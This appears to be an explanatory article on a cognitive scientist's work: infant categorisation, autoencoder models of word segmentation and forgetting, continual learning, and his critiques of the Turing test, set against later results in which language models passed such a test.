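Both predictions held. The 56.1% was not reliably above chance, although the group had only 12 infants, so a weak preference could have gone undetected. The difference between 56.1% and 72.7% was statistically significant. Control experiments showed that infants could tell the individual animals apart and did not simply prefer looking at these cats.

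Adults sorted the same pictures into cats and dogs almost perfectly. The infants seem to have formed their categories from the pictures they saw during the experiment, without using any knowledge of cats and dogs from home. In 2000, Mareschal and colleagues claimed that infants and autoencoders belong to the same broad class of learning systems, but explicitly denied that an infant's brain is an autoencoder.

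Later work connected these experiments to forgetting. Mareschal, Quinn and French (2002) used the model to predict that if infants learned the two categories one after the other, new learning would interfere with old learning more in one order than in the other. An experiment with 3- to 4-month-olds confirmed this. Mermillod and colleagues (2013) qualified the original account, finding that the model's asymmetry also depended on how the animals' features varied together. They suggested that this might explain why the asymmetry disappears in 10-month-olds.

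### Finding words in a stream of speech

French and Mareschal then used autoencoders to study how infants find words in speech. Speakers do not pause between most words, yet infants can pick some words out by 8 months. The standard explanation is that they notice which syllables tend to follow which. In "hungry monkey", for example, "gry" is very likely to follow "hun", but many different syllables can follow "gry", so a word probably ends there.

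In *TRACX*, French, Addyman and Mareschal (2011) proposed that learners recognise chunks they have heard before and do not need to predict what comes next. TRACX is an autoencoder that receives two items at a time, such as neighbouring syllables, and learns to reproduce them. At first it reproduces every pair badly, but pairs within words recur more often than pairs across word boundaries, so it learns them better.

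When the error for a pair falls below a threshold, TRACX treats the pair as a single chunk. On the next step, it puts the pair's hidden-layer pattern in the first input position and the next syllable in the second, so a two-syllable chunk can become part of a three-syllable one, and so on. If the error is not below the threshold, the network moves on by one syllable.

French and colleagues reported that TRACX matched existing data on how people divide up sequences better than two leading models, PARSER and the simple recurrent network, which learns by predicting the next item. They also ran a new experiment on whether 8-month-olds use backward probabilities, meaning how likely a given syllable is to have come just before the current one. TRACX relies on recognition, which suits this kind of information because the network learns the pair of syllables as a whole.

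The threshold was awkward because it was an ordinary programming rule in a network that was supposed to learn everything through its weights. In their talk *TRACX2*, French and Mareschal (2017) joked about a critic asking what an "IF-THEN-ELSE statement" was doing there. The revised model, TRACX2, has no such sharp cut-off. The more familiar a pair is, the more its hidden-layer pattern contributes to the next input, so chunks form gradually. Mareschal and French applied this version to how infants learn sequences of images.

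For the 2023 study of melody, Defays and colleagues trained TRACX2 on simple French children's songs. The input was the intervals between successive notes, so changing a tune's key did not change the input. The network learned to recognise common short runs of intervals, just as it had with syllables.

### Do networks still forget?

Catastrophic forgetting is now the central problem in the field of continual learning. Bayle, Mermillod and French (2025) divide the field's methods into three groups in *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* Some limit changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, some add new parts to the network, and some replay old examples or artificial substitutes for them.

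Robins's pseudopatterns are an early example of replay. French had also worked on something close to the first approach. In *Using noise to compute error surfaces in connectionist networks* (2002), he and Nick Chater used random inputs to estimate how changing the weights would affect the error on old items. They could then train the network towards weights that suited both old and new items.

French returned to the subject in 2022 with Julien Pourcel and Ngoc-Son Vu. Their method, Dynamic Sparse Distributed Memory, builds on a memory design by Pentti Kanerva that French had held up as an example in 1991. Kanerva's memory has a million storage locations and writes each item to only about a thousand of them, so items rarely interfere until the memory starts to fill up. The 2022 version creates locations as data arrive, so it can keep growing. It learns from one example at a time and can classify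 images at any point.

In the 2022 method, another network, already trained on a large collection of photographs, first turns each image into a list of features. Bayle and colleagues examined how much this network contributed to the results. They averaged the same features for each class and assigned every new image to the class with the nearest average. This simple method cannot forget, because each class has its own average. It did slightly better than the 2022 method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Much of the apparent success at continual learning therefore came from the earlier training. Bayle and colleagues also found that this benefit disappears when new data are very unlike the training photographs.

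Their alternative, OPRE, cuts images into small patches and discards those that closely resemble patches already stored. To classify an image, it trains a new network on all the patches it has kept. OPRE matched the best reported results for methods that learn from one example at a time, on both sets of images and without any earlier training. But it keeps a compressed copy of the data, so it avoids the problem of getting a network to learn new things without losing old ones.

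Networks that continue learning still forget an old task quickly and permanently if they stop training on it while learning a new one, according to the University of Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026), an article on research with KU Leuven. If they keep training on the old task, they can usually perform both by the end, but their performance on the old task still drops when the new training begins and recovers only later. Researchers call this dip the "stability gap". The Groningen and Leuven researchers are now asking whether the same thing happens to people.

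## What has he argued about the Turing test and machine intelligence?

French argued that a machine could not imitate people's answers in the Turing test without having lived a human life. Years of living in a human body and a particular culture give people a vast web of unconscious associations, which such a machine would lack. His later experiments with infants involved a similar idea on a smaller scale, as the infants formed their categories from the pictures they were shown.

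French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, separated two claims in Turing's 1950 article. The philosophical claim is that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent, and French agreed with it. The practical claim is that people would be able to build such a machine fairly soon. Turing predicted that by 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questions. French disputed the practical claim, and thought that if it was false, the test was of little use.

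### A test for seagulls

He explained the problem with a parable. On a Nordic island, the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight and fail. A thrown pebble moves through the air, smoke stays up, and penguins have wings and feathers, but none of these properties seems to be enough for flight. So they settle for a test in which they watch a seagull and a machine on two radar screens, and certify that the machine can fly if they can never tell which is which. They agree that a machine that fails may still be able to fly. But helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would all fail, so the test is for flying like a seagull, perhaps only like a seagull from their island.

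French thought the Turing test was flawed because it could detect only human intelligence. He also objected that it gives a yes or no answer, although intelligence comes in degrees, from spiders to sparrows to dogs to adult humans.

### What the interrogator could ask

French assumed that the interrogator could try out her questions on other people before the test, and that everyone involved came from the same culture, which the machine would pretend to belong to. He also assumed that, for the foreseeable future, no computer would live as people do, though he thought it possible in theory to build one that could fall off bicycles and taste strawberries.

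He calls a question "subcognitive" if the answer reveals something about the unconscious level of the mind, especially the strength of the associations between concepts. Tabletop's Slipnet is a very small model of a network of such associations. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". The interrogator can time a group of people on a list of words the day before the test, then give the same list to both candidates. The candidate with times closer to the group's average is probably the human. To imitate these times, a machine would need the strength of the association between every two concepts people have, including the steps in baking a cake, whose associations depend on the order in which people do them.

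Because critics might call this unfair, on the grounds that reaction times seem to have little to do with intelligence, French also offered questions that look more intellectual. The interrogator asks for a rating from 0 to 10 of "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star. "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a cereal because it brings to mind words like "flub", "ugly" and "blob". "Flugly" also brings to mind "ugly", but for a teddy bear it suggests "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling as well, so it seems rather sweet. A programmer could not store all the answers, because an interrogator can invent a practically unlimited number of words. French thought that an interrogator could almost certainly identify the human with 50 to 100 such questions.

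Ordinary words work just as well. No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in them, but people think of this at once when asked to rate "dry leaves as hiding places". French guessed that their rating would be about 4.

He then argued that no rule could exclude such questions, because anyone testing for intelligence has to ask about categories and analogies, and the answers depend on unconscious associations and even on the body. For example, someone exactly like us but with eyes on their knees would experience cycling, long trousers and crowded corridors differently, and enough questions would reveal this.

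In his review *The Turing Test* (French, 2000), he showed how hard it is to limit a conversation to one subject. Asking whether Ronald Reagan wore a shirt to meet Mikhail Gorbachev seems irrelevant in a test about international politics, but the same question about Gandhi meeting Winston Churchill is relevant because Gandhi went shirtless to make a political point.

Stevan Harnad proposed a harder test in which the interrogator could see and touch the candidates. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (French, 2000), French replied that this was unnecessary because written questions can already reveal physical differences and the ordinary test is too hard as it is.

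French gave good reasons to think that people's answers depend on associations from experience, and that nobody could program all of these by hand. His conclusion that a machine has to live like a person to acquire them does not follow, because people's associations also influence what they write, and a machine might learn them from text. He did not consider this possibility in 1990.

The philosopher Dale Jacquette made a different objection in 1993. He accused French of treating passing the test as a necessary condition for intelligence, when Turing had offered it as a sufficient one. French responded in *Refocusing the debate on the Turing test* (1995). His original article already contains an answer, because the seagull philosophers agree that failing the test proves nothing. French was objecting that a sufficient condition is not much use if only humans can meet it. Jacquette had a better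 point when he said that French simply assumed that intelligent machines were possible, since the test can't miss intelligent machines if there can't be any.

### Answers from 350 million web pages

Peter Turney, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, agreed that the test was too strong, but not that a machine needed a body to answer subcognitive questions. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried some of French's examples on a program designed to find synonyms. It used a search engine that covered about 350 million English web pages, and measured how strongly two words were associated by how often they appeared close together:

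score = pages with word A within ten words of word B ÷ all pages with word B

More elaborate versions of this score got about 74% of the questions right on two synonym tests for learners of English. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5% on one of these tests.

Turney rated "Flugly" by searching for words beginning with "Flu" near "actress", "accountant" and "bear". He counted only pages that also contained "glamorous", "movie" and "teddy" respectively, then converted the scores to a scale from 1 to 10.

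| "Flugly" as a name for | Pages with a match | All pages counted | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| a glamorous Hollywood actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |
| an accountant in a W.C. Fields film | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| a child's teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |

French would have put them in the same order. The program also rated coconut shells as better musical instruments than radios, and radios as better than banana peels. Turney fixed the method for each question in advance and tried only once, but he checked the ratings against people's opinions only in an informal survey. Some matches were also unrelated to the name. The one page for "actress" was about a campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board, and many of the teddy bears were probably called Fluffy.

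French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tested the program on new questions. They asked 26 students to rate lawyers as things such as sharks, telephones and kangaroos. The students thought lawyers were most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. The program rated them highest as computers, cats and telephones, and lowest as slimeballs. Out of 20 common first names, it picked John as the best for both a father and a mother. Its ratings of the names for fathers and for mothers had a correlation of 0.99, because texts that mention fathers usually mention mothers too.

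They also explained that the program was good at synonyms because writers avoid repeating a word, so "blunder" and "mistake" often appear close together. "Banana split" and "medicine" rarely do, but people can still rate a banana split as a medicine, perhaps by remembering the ice cream they had after a tonsil operation.

Finally, they argued that even a better program would fail. A well-informed interrogator would try her questions on the program before the test and keep only those it answered differently from people. The program could pass only if she found no such questions.

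The experiments show that Turney's program could not answer subcognitive questions reliably. French and Labiouse predicted that methods based on which words occur together would most likely never do so. Large language models also learn from text, but they learn far more than which words appear near each other, and they do not confuse fathers' names with mothers'.

The argument about choosing questions in advance is stronger, but it changes what the test would prove. An interrogator who can study the machine beforehand may find any consistent difference between it and people, whatever the cause. Identifying the machine this way would not show that it failed because it had never lived as a human.

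### Mindless programs

French also used subcognitive questions to argue against a proposed alternative to the Turing test. In *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*, Stuart Watt argued that the original test relies on people's natural tendency to see minds in others, and suggested making the machine the judge. The machine would pass if it could tell people from machines in the cases where a human judge could, and only in those cases.

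French replied in 1996 that a program with no intelligence could do this. It would need only a list of subcognitive questions and the average human answers. It could put the questions to both candidates and choose as the human the one whose answers were closer to the averages. This works only if, as French assumes, such questions reliably separate people from machines. If they do, judging is much easier than imitating, and success as a judge is poor evidence of a mind.

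French was less worried that a mindless program could pass the original test. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that stores every possible hour-long conversation. It would need at least 10^1500 strings of 20 words, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible. French objected that Turing was talking about real computers. His objection is a fair defence of the test in practice, but it does not answer Block's philosophical point that the right behaviour alone does not guarantee intelligence.

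### Two articles in 2012

French published two articles for the centenary of Turing's birth. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (French, 2012), published in *Science* in April, he suggested that the test might come "out of retirement". He began with an experiment in which readers put their palms together, fold down the two middle fingers until their knuckles touch, and try to separate each of the other pairs of fingers in turn. The ring fingers will not move apart. A computer without hands cannot try this, but French pointed out that somebody had probably described the result online, where a program could find it.

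One research project had already recorded 85% of a child's waking life from birth to age three, about 200,000 hours of audio and video. French then imagined that millions of people recorded everything they saw, heard, said and read, and that software could analyse it all. He asked whether it was "so far-fetched" that a machine could use this data to build a network of associations similar enough to a person's to pass the test.

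In December, French (2012) was much less hopeful in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, an article for the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He used the same finger experiment as an example of an "unfair" question. Even if a computer found the answer online, he argued, questions about thousands of other odd facts about human bodies and minds could give it away. He was "convinced" that no machine would pass the test in the foreseeable future, and thought researchers should stop trying to build one that could.

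French preferred a computer that admitted to being one. It could refuse questions about pins and needles but still discuss romantic poetry or the financial crisis, much as an unmarried priest can advise couples using what he has learned from married people. He also expected that people would eventually have to accept that computers understood things, though not in the way humans do. He suggested better goals for AI, such as discovering and proving elegant new theorems, finding links between diseases and behaviour, and spotting analogies between two pictures.

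The two articles differ on whether a machine needs a human life of its own to pass the test. In April, French wrote that records of other people's lives might be enough. In December, he repeated his 1990 claim that a machine without our experience could not pass, and said little about why the recordings would not help, except that some question would always remain. The articles do not strictly contradict each other, because the first is about what a machine might do with an enormous amount of data and suitable software, while the second is a forecast. He seems to have kept to the later view, since his list of press interviews includes one for BYU Radio in July 2014 titled "We're far from passing the Turing Test".

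Eugene Joseph, whose company North Side was developing conversational characters, objected in a letter to *Communications of the ACM*. He argued that a believable assistant has to relate to human perception and emotion, and that people enjoy dealing with machines that seem human. He said his company was still far from passing the test but making good progress. In his 2013 reply, French called the claim of progress "delusional", cynical, or a sign that Joseph did not understand how hard the test was. He suggested asking Joseph's robot whether a person could put her little finger all the way up her nose. The reply was harsh, given Joseph's concession, and French did not address Joseph's point that human-like behaviour could be useful even if it fooled nobody.

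### How the forecast has held up

In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported a three-party test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person.

| Program | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
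| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a human-like persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to adopt the same persona | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Interrogators were right about GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%. A machine that had not lived a human life had therefore passed a test close to the one Turing described, 13 years after French said this would not happen in the foreseeable future.

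Turing's threshold is not very demanding, though. ELIZA is a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, yet interrogators correctly told it apart from a real person in only 77% of cases, not much more than Turing's 70%.

French had a harder test in mind, mainly because his interrogator is an expert who has already collected human answers for comparison. The length of the conversation matters less, since in 1990 he deliberately kept his list of questions short to stay close to Turing's five minutes. Jones and Bergen's experiment does not show how GPT-4.5 would do against such an interrogator.

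To find out, researchers could survey a large group of people on new questions, put the same questions to a language model and to other people, and see whose answers were closer to the group's averages. French expected the human answers to be closer. But individuals have quirks, while a language model learns from the writing of millions of people and might predict the average better than a typical person. In that case, French's rule would misidentify the machine as the human.

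Some of his examples no longer work. Language models can easily answer the question about the little finger, although they have no bodies. His advice has held up better than his forecast. Most people who use chatbots know they are talking to a machine and want information or help from it. AI systems have also proved mathematically important theorems, as he hoped. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the most important result of the year so far in computational complexity.

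### Talks on the Singularity

French has also spoken about the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people and their progress escapes human control. He gave a talk called "Artificial Intelligence: In Search of Context or Is the Singularity Really Near?" in Paris in May 2018, and one with the same title at a Rotary Club in Arlon, Belgium, in September 2021. His 2019 talk at Saclay was also about the "dreaded" Singularity. On 8 December 2022, just over a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he gave a talk at Cergy-Pontoise, near Paris, called *Les ordinateurs plus intelligents que nous ? Rien à craindre pour l'instant* ("Computers more intelligent than us? Nothing to fear for now").

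The titles suggest that he doubted the Singularity was close, but not why. None of the publications French listed in January 2023 has a title about AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) or government regulation of AI.

In *The Turing Test* (2000), French asked how much like humans machines would have to be before it became wrong to destroy or exploit them. He predicted that people would judge this by something very like Turing's test. By his own argument, that would be a poor standard, because it could leave an intelligent machine unprotected just for being unlike a human.
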